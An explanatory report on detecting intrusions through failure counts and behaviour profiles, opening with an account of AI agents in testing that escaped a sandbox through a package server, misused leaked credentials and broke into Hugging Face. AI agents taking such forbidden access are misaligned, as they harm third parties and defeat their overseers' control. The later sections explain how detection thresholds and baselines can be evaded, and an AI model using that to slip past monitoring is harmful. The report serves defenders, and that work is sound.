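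Hugging Face could see the requests to its own systems and check what those systems returned. It could not see why the agents made those requests or what they had tried elsewhere. When it published its July disclosure, it did not know whether the attacker was using a company's hosted model or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run.

The owner of the machines can see programs running and connections going out, but may have no reason to find them odd. The agents' base was a code-testing application belonging to a customer of Modal, and its normal purpose was to run other people's code. Modal said in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) that the customer's code had a vulnerability and that its own platform was not compromised. The agents also created almost a million links on a link-shortening site. The site's owner was probably in the best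 position to notice them, but they were still public more than two months later. Some owners learn of their part by accident. Three of the Swarm traces researchers work at Parse, a startup, and found out in September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use its product in June.

The company running the model has the most revealing records, including the agents' instructions, reasoning and commands, but only when the attacker uses its service. Anthropic could report on GTG-1002 because the group had used its hosted models. Nobody would hold equivalent records for an attacker who ran an open-weight model privately.

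OpenAI had the records but did not at first understand them. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. The credentials, server name and storage account linked the two cases, but matching them required records from both companies.

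### The signals at OpenAI before the intrusion

OpenAI's report lists warning signs from well before July. On 8 May, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to make the package server reach the internet. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server, and around the same time an internal team saw both the messages and some forbidden internet access.

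In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed Hugging Face since May. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) carries the story in full. Part of the story comes from a report that OpenAI itself published in August. According to that report, an agent looking for a biology file on 13 May used a Hugging Face user's credential that was already public, and on 26 May agents used six such credentials, creating a repository and setting up a relay on Hugging Face's hosting service.

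Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, told Reuters that agents had probed Hugging Face as early as 13 May, taking over two user accounts and sending oddly formatted files to its servers. OpenAI's timeline dates the first confirmed file written to any outside platform to 26 May, so either the timeline is incomplete or OpenAI and Wiedermann-Moeller are counting different things. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity he found. Two outside experts who reviewed his evidence agreed that it matched the agents' known behaviour. The claim that agents probed Hugging Face in May is therefore well supported, but neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence that this activity was part of the July attack, and there is no sign that it led to a breach.

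The overloaded package server was the most visible signal. By the time it crashed, agents had held administrator rights on it for eight days, since 26 June. An attacker that made fewer requests might have kept its access longer.

On 6 July, hours after OpenAI rebuilt the server, the new server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. About 35 hours later, an attempt succeeded. The three rejections deserved a look because the server had just been rebuilt after a break-in, though so few are easy to overlook on a server that handles software downloads for many jobs.

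No single grouping key would have linked all of this evidence. Grouping by workload would have separated the May events, which came from training runs, from the ExploitGym tests in June. Grouping by the shared credential would have mixed the agents with ordinary jobs. Grouping by target would probably have worked best because most of the signs involved the package server, but it would have missed the use of Hugging Face credentials on 13 May, which went through a different service. The evidence was also split among staff. An internal team had seen the messages in May, but OpenAI says that incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the message board when they dealt with the July outage.

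OpenAI believes that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents were often explicit about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after learning what to look for, and it doesn't say how often the same monitor would have alerted staff about harmless runs.

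## Detecting attacks by counting failures

Once a defender has grouped failures by source, the simplest test is to count them and raise an alert when the count passes a fixed limit, such as ten failures from one address in a minute. Fixed limits take little computation and catch many crude attacks, but an attacker can avoid them by slowing down or using more sources. More sensitive tests compare failures with successes, add up small excesses in failures over time, or pool failures across a whole site. All these tests depend on the attacker failing more often than ordinary users do.

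### Fixed limits

*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) describes the thresholds in two widely used intrusion detection programs. Snort flagged any address that contacted five different machines within 60 seconds. At the two laboratories in the study, Bro, now called Zeek, flagged an address after it contacted 20 different machines. For common services such as web pages and mail, Bro counted only failed connections.

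Past login records can help set a limit on failures. In *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, Javed and Paxson (2013) studied eight years of remote logins at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Successful logins rarely followed more than ten failures in an hour, and the few that followed more than 20 turned out to come from badly configured scripts. Javed and Paxson therefore set a limit of 20 failures against one server in an hour with no success. This limit identified 7,476 attacking machines, which had made an average of 383 attempts each.

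An attacker who knows or guesses the limit can stay below it. Lawrence Berkeley had 131,836 network addresses when Jung and colleagues studied it. A single source trying four addresses a minute could have covered them all in 23 days without reaching Snort's limit. A hundred sources, each trying four a minute, could have done so in five and a half hours.

Attackers were already spreading their guesses across many machines in 2008. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) reports an attack in which the machines worked through usernames in alphabetical order, starting at "aaa". The target received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from unique addresses, and at most 20 an hour from all sources combined. *The Hail Mary Cloud And The Lessons Learned* (Hansteen, 2013) describes a network of hijacked computers that guessed passwords in this way and went largely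 unnoticed for several years. In one 78-day period, two servers in Norway recorded 44,513 attempts from 4,158 machines, or about 11 per machine.

Counting failures per account doesn't solve the problem. A site can prevent endless guessing at one account by locking it after three wrong passwords, but such rules are uncommon. Herley and Schechter (2019), in *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale*, cite a 2018 study in which 131 of 182 websites had no limit on guessing or only limits that were easy to evade. Even if a site has a strict lock, an attacker can try one or two common passwords on each of millions of accounts without triggering it. Some of these guesses will succeed, because about 100 common passwords open roughly 5% of accounts.

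### Threshold Random Walk

A plain count of failures also ignores successes. Twenty failures are probably harmless if the same visitor also made 10,000 successful connections, but not if all 20 of its attempts failed. In traffic from Lawrence Berkeley and a smaller laboratory nearby, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Jung and colleagues found that the share of a visitor's connections that failed separated scanners cleanly from other visitors, while the number of failures did not. Apart from the machines already known to be hostile, most visitors failed either almost every time or almost never.

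They used this difference to build a sequential test called Threshold Random Walk, which updates after each observation and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The test uses only a source's first connection to each machine, so repeated tries at the same dead address count once.

Suppose a harmless source succeeds on 80% of its first connections and a scanner on 20%. A failure then has probability 0.8 if the source is a scanner and 0.2 if it is harmless, so a failure is four times as likely to come from a scanner. A success is four times as likely to come from a harmless source. If the results are independent of one another, the evidence from each can be multiplied:

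evidence = product of P(result | hostile) / P(result | harmless)

The evidence starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 4, and each success divides it by 4. The test flags the source when the evidence reaches an upper limit, accepts the source as harmless when the evidence falls to a lower limit, and otherwise waits for another connection.

The limits follow from the error rates the defender will accept. With a detection rate d of 99% and a false-positive rate f of 1%, they are

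upper limit = d / f = 0.99 / 0.01 = 99

lower limit = (1 − d) / (1 − f) = 0.01 / 0.99 = 1/99

If a series of results takes the evidence to 99, a scanner is at least 99 times as likely to produce that series as a harmless source is. This is also true of all such series combined, so the chance of flagging a scanner is at least 99 times the chance of flagging a harmless source. The chance of flagging a scanner cannot exceed 1, so the chance of flagging a harmless source cannot exceed 1/99, or about 1%. This upper limit holds however many connections the test needs.

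Three failures in a row bring the evidence to 64, and a fourth brings it to 256, which is over the limit. With these settings, the test amounts to subtracting successes from failures and stopping when the difference reaches four in either direction. The result doesn't depend on timing, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading the same failures over a day instead of a minute, provided the defender keeps the running total that long.

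### Results at two laboratories

Jung and colleagues ran the test on 24 hours of recorded traffic from each laboratory and compared its results with those from the fixed limits in Bro and Snort. The table shows the results for Lawrence Berkeley, excluding worms and some traffic that Bro was not set up to assess.

| | Threshold Random Walk | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known scanners flagged, of 121 | 121 | 121 | 63 |
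| Suspected scanners flagged, of 692 | 659 | 0 | 28 |
| Apparently harmless sources flagged, of 2,811 | 30 | 0 | 57 |
| Average machines contacted before the alert | 4.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |

At ICSI, the sequential test flagged all 7 known scanners and 234 of 236 suspected ones, with no false positives.

These results are good, but parts of the comparison favour one method or another. The "known" scanners were those Bro had flagged, so Bro was guaranteed a perfect score on them. The "suspected" scanners were sources that had failed to connect to more than 80% of the machines they tried, so a test based on the share of failures was bound to find most of them. Jung and colleagues admit that their argument is nearly circular, but it is supported by the fact that the suspected scanners had tried about as many dead addresses as the known ones. The gain in speed is more convincing, because it also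 appears for scanners that Bro caught.

The false-positive rate was about 1%, as intended. This did little harm at Lawrence Berkeley, where hostile sources were common, and 96% of the sources flagged in the comparison were scanners. But in the earlier example of one hostile actor among 10,000, the same rate would give about 100 false alerts for each real one.

In theory, the defender can easily fix this by reducing the target to 1 false positive in 10,000, which raises the upper limit to 9,900. Reaching that limit takes seven straight failures instead of four. This may help less in practice. Of the 30 false positives at Lawrence Berkeley, 29 were web crawlers, which follow links automatically, or proxies, which pass on requests for many users. If a crawler fails most of the time, a higher limit only delays the alert. Alsaleh and van Oorschot found a similar problem in *Revisiting Network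 Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*. On networks where services come and go, the test produces more false positives because harmless visitors keep trying services that have moved or stopped.

### When the attacker fails less often

The test is quick because blind scanning nearly always fails. An attacker with better information will fail less often, and each result then says less about who produced it. The statistician Abraham Wald, who developed sequential testing in the 1940s, found an approximate formula for the average number of observations needed. With s for the attacker's success rate and 0.8 for the harmless one, it is

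average observations ≈ [d ln(d/f) + (1 − d) ln((1 − d)/(1 − f))] / [s ln(s/0.8) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/0.2)]

The numerator is the total evidence required, on a logarithmic scale, which is about 4.5 for the settings above. The denominator is the average evidence from one observation. It falls from 0.83 when s is 0.2 to 0.10 when s is 0.6, and reaches zero when the attacker succeeds as often as everyone else.

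The formula assumes that the defender has set the test for the attacker's true success rate. Defenders rarely know that rate, so the last column of the table shows the results when the test stays set for a success rate of 0.2.

| Attacker's success rate | Average observations with the right setting | Chance of an alert if the test remains set for 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 99.6% |
| 0.4 | 12 | 84% |
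| 0.6 | 43 | 16% |
| 0.7 | 160 | 3% |

A source that succeeds more than half the time tends to drift towards the threshold for being judged harmless, so a wrong setting is worse than one that only delays detection. An attacker with a success rate of 0.6 would probably pass as an ordinary visitor.

Splitting the work among many identities makes this worse. As an illustration only, dividing the 17,600 recovered actions at Hugging Face by the roughly 700 agents that Wijk and colleagues counted gives about 25 actions each. If every agent had a success rate of 0.6 and the test were set correctly, 25 observations would typically bring the evidence to about 14, well short of the threshold of 99. Pooling two agents' records would bring it to nearly 190. The real agents did very unequal amounts of work, and nobody has measured their success rate in this sense.

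It is also not always obvious what counts as a failure. According to Fortune, Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira said that the agent made every destructive request to the company's cloud services in a mode that only simulates the action. A simulated deletion changes nothing, but the attacker can still learn from it what would work. A detector that ignored such requests, or counted them as ordinary successes, would miss a useful sign of exploration.

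An attacker can also raise their success rate by visiting machines they know will answer. In the version that Jung and colleagues tested, the test classified a source as harmless after four successes at the start, then stopped monitoring it. They recognised that mixing real probes with visits to known servers would defeat the test. Mell and Harang (2013) found that an attacker who knows the test is in use can scan a whole network at high speed from one address without detection. They proposed three improvements, which take some extra computing time.

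Combining tests makes evasion harder. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) combined a sequential test with a limit on the rate of new connections. *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) based a sequential test on the rate itself. *Evasion-Resistant Network Scan Detection* (Harang and Mell, 2015) added a method that works at any scanning speed and needs to know only which machines are inside the network. The method wrongly flagged about one incoming flow in three million. Together with Threshold Random Walk and a simple rate limit, it detected 94% of scans, though at least some of them were simulated.

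### The cumulative-sum test

One weakness of Threshold Random Walk is that it can permanently accept a source as harmless based on its past behaviour. The cumulative-sum test never accepts a source permanently. It keeps a running score that rises when there are more failures than usual and falls when there are fewer. The score cannot go below zero, so an attacker can't build up a record of good behaviour to offset later failures.

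For a count x of failures in each hour, the score S changes as follows:

S = max(0, S + x − mean − k)

The mean is the normal number of failures an hour, and k is a small allowance that keeps ordinary variation from building up in S. A common rule is to set k at half the increase the defender most wants to detect. The test raises an alarm when S passes a chosen limit.

Suppose a company normally has 200 failures an hour, with a standard deviation of 20, and sets k to 10 and the alarm limit to 100. An attacker then adds 30 failures an hour, which raises the average to 230. The score now rises by about 230 − 200 − 10 = 20 an hour. If it starts at zero, it passes the limit in about the sixth hour.

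A natural alternative is a fixed limit of 260 failures an hour, three standard deviations above normal. The average count of 230 is below that limit, so only a chance spike would trigger the alarm. The table compares the average number of hours each method takes to raise an alarm, assuming that hourly counts are independent and normally distributed.

| Extra failures an hour | Cumulative sum above 100 | Hourly count above 260 |
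|---|---|---|
| 0 (a false alarm) | 930 hours | 740 hours |
| 10 | 38 hours | 160 hours |
| 30 | 6 hours | 15 hours |
| 100 | 2 hours | 1 hour |

The cumulative sum is much better at finding small, lasting increases, and it raises no more false alarms. The fixed limit detects a large burst slightly sooner, so it makes sense to run both.

An attacker can still avoid detection by adding only a few failures an hour. At five extra failures an hour, the test would take about 140 hours to raise an alarm, and the attacker would have made about 700 attempts by then. The test also needs a reliable mean from a period without attacks. Estimating that mean is a separate problem, because normal activity changes with the time of day and over the year.

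### Pooling the failures of a whole site

The cumulative-sum test can work on any count, including one for a whole organisation, which makes it useful when each source does too little to stand out. Javed and Paxson removed the 7,476 noisy machines that a fixed limit could catch, then used the test to look for coordinated guessing among the remaining logins.

Failure rates are easier to compare when failures are counted in every 100 logins instead of every hour. A quiet hour with two failures in four logins has the same failure rate as a busy one with 25 in 50, but it is far more likely to happen by chance. Batches of 100 avoid this problem because they are all the same size. They also fill faster when an attacker floods the site, which speeds up detection.

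Legitimate users failed about seven times per 100 logins, with a standard deviation of 4.24. If each login had failed independently with the same probability, the standard deviation would have been about 2.6. Failures came in clumps because someone who has forgotten a password tends to fail several times in a row, and some people make more mistakes than others. Javed and Paxson therefore used a beta-binomial distribution, which allows the failure rate to vary. A defender who assumed independence would have set the alarm threshold too low. Threshold Random Walk also assumes independence, which is one reason to treat its theoretical error rates with caution.

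The test is designed to detect ten extra failures per 100 logins, with k set to 5 and the alarm threshold set to 20. At about 500 logins a day, such an attack would trigger the alarm after about a day, by which time the attacker would have made about 50 guesses. An attacker who made no more than about 45 guesses a day across the whole site could expect to stay hidden.

Over the eight years, the test flagged 99 periods of apparently coordinated attack, of which nine were false alarms. Javed and Paxson grouped the other 90 into 35 campaigns involving 9,306 machines. The longest lasted about a month and a half. In one campaign of 88 machines, all the guesses targeted six usernames that existed at the laboratory, and none of the machines appeared in records from four other sites. Attackers broke in during two of the campaigns, and the laboratory seems not to have noticed one of them at the time.

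The number of campaigns somewhat overstates how many only this method could have found. Javed and Paxson say that limiting each source's total failures across the network, instead of its failures on each server, could have caught a large share of them. Only a few were quiet enough to escape both kinds of limit.

The test also raised more false alarms than expected. The model predicted one for every 3,720 batches. Javed and Paxson give this as two a year, but at five batches a day it is one every two years, or about four over the whole period. When they ran the test on data with the attacks removed, it raised 12, which is about three times the prediction but still very manageable.

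A site-wide alarm shows that an attack is probably under way, but not which machines are responsible. To find them, Javed and Paxson first set aside every machine that had previously logged in successfully under the same username, since its owner had no need to guess the password. Among the rest, they looked for machines that had tried the same servers or usernames. This step was partly manual, which was practical because there were so few alarms. It wrongly included 37 harmless machines.

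### Estimating how many logins are hostile

Javed and Paxson's method detects a change in the failure rate, so an attack that was already running when the defender measured the baseline would be included in it. Herley and Schechter's method avoids this problem by estimating the amount of hostile traffic directly. It relies on guessed passwords almost never working. Herley and Schechter put the success rate of guesses at about 0.1% at best.

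Nearly all successful logins at a site under attack must therefore be legitimate. If the defender knows how often legitimate users fail, the number of successes gives the number of legitimate failures, and any failures left over must come from attackers. With F failures, L successes and a legitimate failure rate p,

hostile attempts ≈ F − L × p / (1 − p)

Suppose 24 of every 100 logins fail, and legitimate users fail 5% of the time. The 76 successes are almost all legitimate and make up 95% of legitimate attempts, so legitimate users made about 80 attempts and failed four times. The other 20 failures are hostile, so about 20% of all traffic is hostile. The defender can calculate this without identifying any attackers, regardless of how many addresses the guesses came from.

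The hard part is finding p. Herley and Schechter suggest dividing logins into large groups, for example by account, address range or browser version, and taking the group with the lowest ratio of failures to successes. Password guessing can only raise that ratio, so that group probably has the least attack traffic. The defender should sort accounts into groups using one day's data and measure the groups' ratios on other days, because some groups will have an unusually low ratio on any given day by chance. If several different groups stay at the same low ratio for weeks, they are probably free of attacks.

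If every group contains some attack traffic, the estimate of p will be too high and the estimate of hostile traffic too low. In the example, using 7% instead of 5% reduces the estimated hostile share from 20% to 18%, which hardly matters. But if only 6% of all logins failed, the true hostile share would be about 1%, and the same error would hide it.

The hostile share also helps to judge individual logins, because it is the base rate that most detectors lack. Herley and Schechter give an invented example in which 97% of an attacker's guesses use one of the 100 most common passwords, compared with 0.5% of legitimate failures. Common passwords are therefore 194 times as frequent among the attacker's guesses as among legitimate failures. On accounts with 0.42 hostile attempts for every legitimate one, the odds that a failure with a common password is hostile are 194 × 0.42, or about 81 to 1.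 The same failure is harmless on accounts that no attacker has on its list, but a fixed limit would treat the two cases alike.

The method has not been properly tested. Herley and Schechter supported it with the invented example and an analysis of how errors spread through the formulas, not with real traffic. They explain that any test is difficult because nobody can reliably label individual logins as hostile or legitimate. The method also needs a lot of data. With a true rate of 7%, 100,000 legitimate logins fix p to within about 0.16 percentage points, while 1,000 fix it only to within 1.6. Herley and Schechter think that judging individual logins takes millions of users. Legitimate failure rates must also be similar across the groups, but they differ between phones and computers, so the defender has to analyse the two separately. One study that Herley and Schechter cite found typing errors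 in 9% of password entries on touchscreens, twice the overall rate.

### Which attackers escape

Counting failures works best against attackers who have to guess blindly, such as scanners looking for open services and programs trying common passwords. It can catch them even when they are slow or use thousands of addresses, as long as the defender pools the right records and keeps them long enough. It also slows down the attackers it misses. At 45 guesses a day, an attacker who needed 2,000 attempts would take over six weeks. That is a serious obstacle for an attacker in a hurry, but perhaps not for a patient one with several targets.

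All these tests depend on a gap between the success rates of harmless and hostile users. AI agents narrow that gap, because hostile agents learn from their failures and legitimate agents also guess and fail. If harmless agents succeeded 60% of the time and hostile ones 40%, a sequential test with the right settings would need about 56 observations, compared with 12 when harmless users succeed 80% of the time. If the defender can tell agents from people, separating them before counting would help.

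Counting failures is almost useless against an attacker who already has working credentials. Herley and Schechter exclude stolen passwords from their method for this reason. The agents at Hugging Face had working credentials and may have used them without causing any failures. A defender can detect such use only by noticing that the successful activity is unusual.

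## Detecting departures from normal behaviour

Anomaly detection compares each account, machine or service with its own past behaviour, which can reveal an attacker who uses a stolen credential and causes few failures. An account that usually reads three files a day and suddenly reads 3,000 stands out even if every read succeeds, and even a few failures can be suspicious on an account that rarely has any.

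### Behaviour profiles

Dorothy Denning set out the method in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She assumed that people who break into a system have to use it abnormally. The detector keeps a profile of how each user normally acts on a given program, file or device. Each profile contains a measure, such as the number of failed passwords in an hour, and a statistical description of its usual values. When a new value is too improbable under that description, the detector reports an anomaly.

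One of Denning's models needs only the mean and standard deviation of past values. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a value lies at least d standard deviations from the mean is no more than 1/d², whatever the distribution. This bound is weak, since even at four standard deviations the chance could be as high as about 6%. A defender who wants to call an event one in a million has to assume more about the distribution of the counts.

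SRI, the research institute where Denning developed the model, later built NIDES, which learned separate profiles for users, groups, remote machines and the monitored system as a whole. A group profile is useful for a new account with no history of its own.

Profiles can also cover successful actions. *Bayesian Models Applied to Cyber Security Anomaly Detection Problems* (2020) describes a method applied to 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which included a simulated intrusion from four computers. The method scores how surprising each new connection between two computers is, given their history, then ranks the source computers by their combined scores. Such a method can flag the use of a stolen credential on a server its owner has never visited, even if the login succeeds.

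### Scoring a burst of failures

Suppose a service account, which a program uses instead of a person, normally has 2 denied requests an hour. The Poisson distribution describes the number of events in a period when they happen independently at a steady average rate λ. The probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

With λ = 2, the Poisson probability of a count of 12 or more is about 1.4 in a million. Chebyshev's inequality shows only that the probability is at most 2%, because 12 is about seven standard deviations above the mean. Nearly all the apparent certainty therefore comes from the Poisson assumption.

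A defender who checks 10,000 such accounts every hour runs 240,000 tests a day. Even if no attacker is present and the model is exactly right, about one account will reach 12 by chance every three days. A team could handle that many false alarms, but if the defender tracks 50 measures for each account instead of one, chance alone produces about 16 a day.

The remedy is to set the false-alarm rate for each test by dividing the number of alarms the staff can handle by the number of tests. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) used this rule to control nearly 2,500 detectors together, and a fixed limit meant to allow one alert a minute produced about 0.64 a minute. In the example, one false alarm a week requires a limit that a harmless account crosses once in 1.68 million tests. Under the Poisson model, raising the limit from 12 to 13 is more than enough, so correcting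 for many tests requires only a slightly higher limit if the probabilities are right.

Alarm limits based on an average failure rate are usually wrong, because real failures come in clumps. A program with an expired password retries every few seconds, and one faulty update makes hundreds of machines fail together. The rate also changes over the day. If one 2 a.m. job causes all 48 of an account's daily denials, the account averages 2 an hour, but a limit of 12 an hour would raise an alarm every night.

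In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean, λ. *Malware in the Future* (2017) found a variance about 15 times the mean in weekly counts of security events. The negative binomial distribution can describe such counts because its second parameter, κ, raises the variance to λ(1 + κ). Javed and Paxson modelled login failures with a beta-binomial distribution for a similar reason. In simulations for physics experiments, *Bayesian Superiority in On/Off analysis* (2026) found that tests designed for Poisson counts gave extra false positives once κ reached just 0.1.

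The table applies this distribution to the 10,000 accounts, still with a mean of 2 denials an hour.

| Variance divided by mean | Chance of 12 or more in an hour | False alarms a day | Limit for at most one false alarm in three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Poisson) | 1.4 in a million | 0.3 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 285 in a million | 68 | 18 |
| 2 | 1,709 in a million | 410 | 24 |
| 3 | 7,707 in a million | 1,850 | 34 |

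Raising the limit brings alarms back to a tolerable number, but more attacks go undetected. An attacker who adds exactly ten failures an hour has a 59% chance of triggering the Poisson limit in any given hour. If the variance is twice the mean and the defender has raised the limit to 24, that chance falls to 0.05%.

A separate profile for each hour of the week can recover some of this loss. The nightly job would no longer raise alarms, and a few denials at 3 p.m. would stand out. But four weeks of history provide only four observations for each of the 168 hours, so the defender needs months of data or has to combine similar hours.

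### Sommer and Paxson's objections

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why companies used so little of the large body of research on anomaly detection. They argued that intrusion detection is an unusually poor fit for machine learning.

A false alarm uses up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage, whereas an online shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing. Normal traffic also varies far more than researchers tend to expect, even within one network. A detector flags unusual activity, but the operator still has to work out whether it is harmful. Sommer and Paxson added that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to past examples than at finding things unlike any of them, and that researchers lack realistic data for testing.

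They advised researchers to aim at a narrow class of attack and to understand why a detector works. Counting denials per service account fits this advice fairly well, because a denied request is already a sign that someone tried something they were not allowed to do. An unusual number of denials is therefore better evidence of an attack than an unusual volume of traffic, though it still doesn't distinguish an attacker from a broken script.

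### Tests on process activity

Much recent research uses provenance graphs, which record how programs, files and network connections on a machine affect one another. If a web server starts a command shell that then writes a file, the graph links all three. A detector learns what normal graphs look like and flags the parts that differ. Many papers report near-perfect results.

In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight leading detectors of this kind in one framework and concluded that they were "not viable for practical deployment". A much simpler neural network did at least as well on five of seven DARPA datasets. It learns to predict what kind of action links two items, using only text such as file paths and commands.

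Part of the earlier success came from generous scoring. Bilot and Pasquier (2025) explain in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* that some papers counted everything within two steps of a malicious item as malicious. They labelled thousands of items in each DARPA dataset as part of an attack, but a manual check found only 41 to 123. A detector could score well while leaving an analyst with thousands of harmless items to read. The same detector could also give very different results when run twice with identical settings.

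In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) compared learned detectors with an allowlist, a simpler method that flags any program whose name or location did not appear in the training data. On all four main datasets, at the chosen alarm limits, the allowlist had the best balance between the share of its alerts that were correct and the share of attack processes it found. But it still did not perform well. On the dataset where it did best, it found about 60% of the attack's processes, and about 18% of its alerts were correct. On another, it found only about 1% of the processes.

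The allowlist's win depends partly on where the researchers set the limits. With a lower limit, their own learned detector clearly beat the allowlist on the dataset with the most complete records, but a defender could not have known in advance which limit would work. An allowlist also misses attackers who use programs already on the machine, and AI agents can do much of their work with ordinary command-line tools and stolen credentials.

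These tests also show that a detector can raise an alarm without being able to trace the attack. On one dataset, 88% of the processes that Bilot's simple network flagged belonged to an attack, but it flagged well under 1% of the attack's processes. It might alert a defender to a campaign but give little help in finding which attempts succeeded.

The DARPA data come from staged exercises with artificial background activity, which makes attacks easier to spot. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested five detectors on records from customers of a large technology company. It measured how often each detector ranked a malicious item above a harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. The detectors averaged 61% on an attack that had hijacked more than 2,000 cloud machines to mine cryptocurrency, and 57% on a long-running theft of information. Nodlink scored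 over 90% on both, mainly because it uses the text of commands and the attackers' commands looked odd.

Normal behaviour varied as much as Sommer and Paxson had warned. On one machine where new programs appeared every day, three of the five detectors wrongly flagged more than 23% of items in a week without attacks. For two of them, about half the false alarms came from items that appeared in the training data, but rarely, including more than 2,000 scripts that collected hardware information. Detectors trained on one machine and tested on another scored about a quarter lower on average, which makes it hard for a company with thousands of machines to use one profile for all of them.

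In their second attack, the attacker had entered before anyone installed a detector, so the "normal" data contained the attack. Nodlink still flagged most of the malicious activity because it was rare compared with everything else. If an exploratory attack makes thousands of attempts during the training period, its activity might not be rare enough for this to work.

Grouping repeated alerts made the results more usable. On the mining attack, Nodlink produced about 67,000 alerts, of which 27,329 were correct. Many came from the same programs running repeatedly, and the alerts traced back to 433 distinct items, few enough for a team to check. Of those items, 112 were malicious.

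Xiao and colleagues also tried grouping similar processes and dismissing groups that occur often. This cut Nodlink's false-positive rate on the changing machine from about 25% to about 10%. But it is risky against an exploratory attacker, whose script may run thousands of times and form one of the largest groups. A defender would do better to inspect at least one member of every group and use frequency only to decide how many more to inspect.

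The newer evidence mostly supports Sommer and Paxson. It gives little reason to expect a general detector of "abnormal" behaviour to work on a real network without a lot of local adjustment. Feng and Sakurai similarly conclude that neural networks for network detection remain hard to deploy after more than two decades of research. Profiles can still be useful, since Nodlink did well where attackers' commands differed clearly from ordinary ones.

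### Harmless programs that fail often

A company's own software now produces much of the behaviour that behavioural profiles are meant to detect. Vulnerability scanners check every machine for known weaknesses. Automated tests send thousands of bad inputs on purpose. Coding agents work by trial and error, much as attacking agents do.

Running such a program under a person's account is the worst arrangement. Suppose a developer causes 2 denials an hour, while her coding agent sometimes causes 40 in ten minutes. A profile that covers both has to allow 40 denials in ten minutes, so an attacker who steals her password can make that many failed attempts in the same time without standing out. If the agent has its own account, her profile can stay narrow while the agent's allows for its bursts of denials.

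The company can also require each automated program to have a written declaration listing its owner, the machine it runs on, its schedule and the systems it may access. The defender can then check whether a failure falls outside the declaration, which often matters more than the number of failures.

| Program | Failures to expect | What should still raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanner | Refused connections and rejected inputs on listed machines | Use of a stolen password, or scanning outside its schedule |
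| Automated tests | Thousands of deliberate errors on test systems | Any request to a live system |
| Coding agent | Missing files and denied commands in its own project | Use of another account's credential, or attempts to reach unrelated systems |

Narrow permissions support this approach because forbidden attempts fail and leave a clear record, as when the test program tries to reach the payroll database. However, they also cause more harmless denials, because an agent that has not been told its limits keeps attempting actions that are blocked. Giving the agent a list of what it may use should reduce these denials and make the remaining ones more informative.

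An attacker can hide by taking over a declared program. The declared program can also be the attacker, as it was when OpenAI's staff traced suspicious scanning to a known test run and let it continue. An exemption should therefore cover only specific actions against specific targets.

### How an attacker can shift the baseline

Profiles have to change because companies add staff, software and machines. An attacker can use these profile changes to train the detector to classify hostile activity as normal.

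The service account in the earlier example averages 2 harmless denials an hour, following a Poisson distribution. Every month, the detector recalculates the mean and sets a new limit that harmless denials should exceed by chance only about once in a million hours. An attacker that knows this spreads its attempts evenly over time.

| Month | Mean in the profile | Alarm limit | Hostile attempts an hour | Chance of an alarm that month |
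|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 16% |
| 2 | 5 | 19 | 8 | under 1% |
| 3 | 10 | 29 | 18 | under 1% |

Over 90 days, the attacker makes 20,880 attempts, more than Hugging Face recovered from its whole intrusion, and has about an 83% chance of triggering no alarm. The example is close to a worst case because this attacker is unusually patient and well informed.

A cumulative-sum test with a fixed mean of 2 would detect the first month's activity in about half a day. The simplest protection is therefore to keep an old profile that does not update, and compare current behaviour with both that and the updating profile. The old profile will also raise alarms whenever the company changes how it uses the account, so somebody has to approve each new baseline. This is practical for a few hundred important service accounts, but probably not for every account in a large company.

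### Using language models to sort alerts

All these methods produce alerts that someone has to read, and language models now do part of that work. *REFINE* (2026) cites research showing that analysts use the models mainly to understand alerts rather than to decide how to respond. It also points out that companies change their criteria for a serious alert over time, so a model with fixed instructions can become out of date.

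Some systems have the model judge an alert using a few log lines supplied with it. Others give it only the alert and let it search the company's records. *CORTEX* (2025) splits the work among several models and requires them to base decisions on evidence they retrieve.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested five methods of organising such a search. They replayed four days of recorded company activity and gave each method the same 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. Almost all the attack alerts came from failed web requests by someone looking for hidden pages and vulnerable software. The methods missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts.

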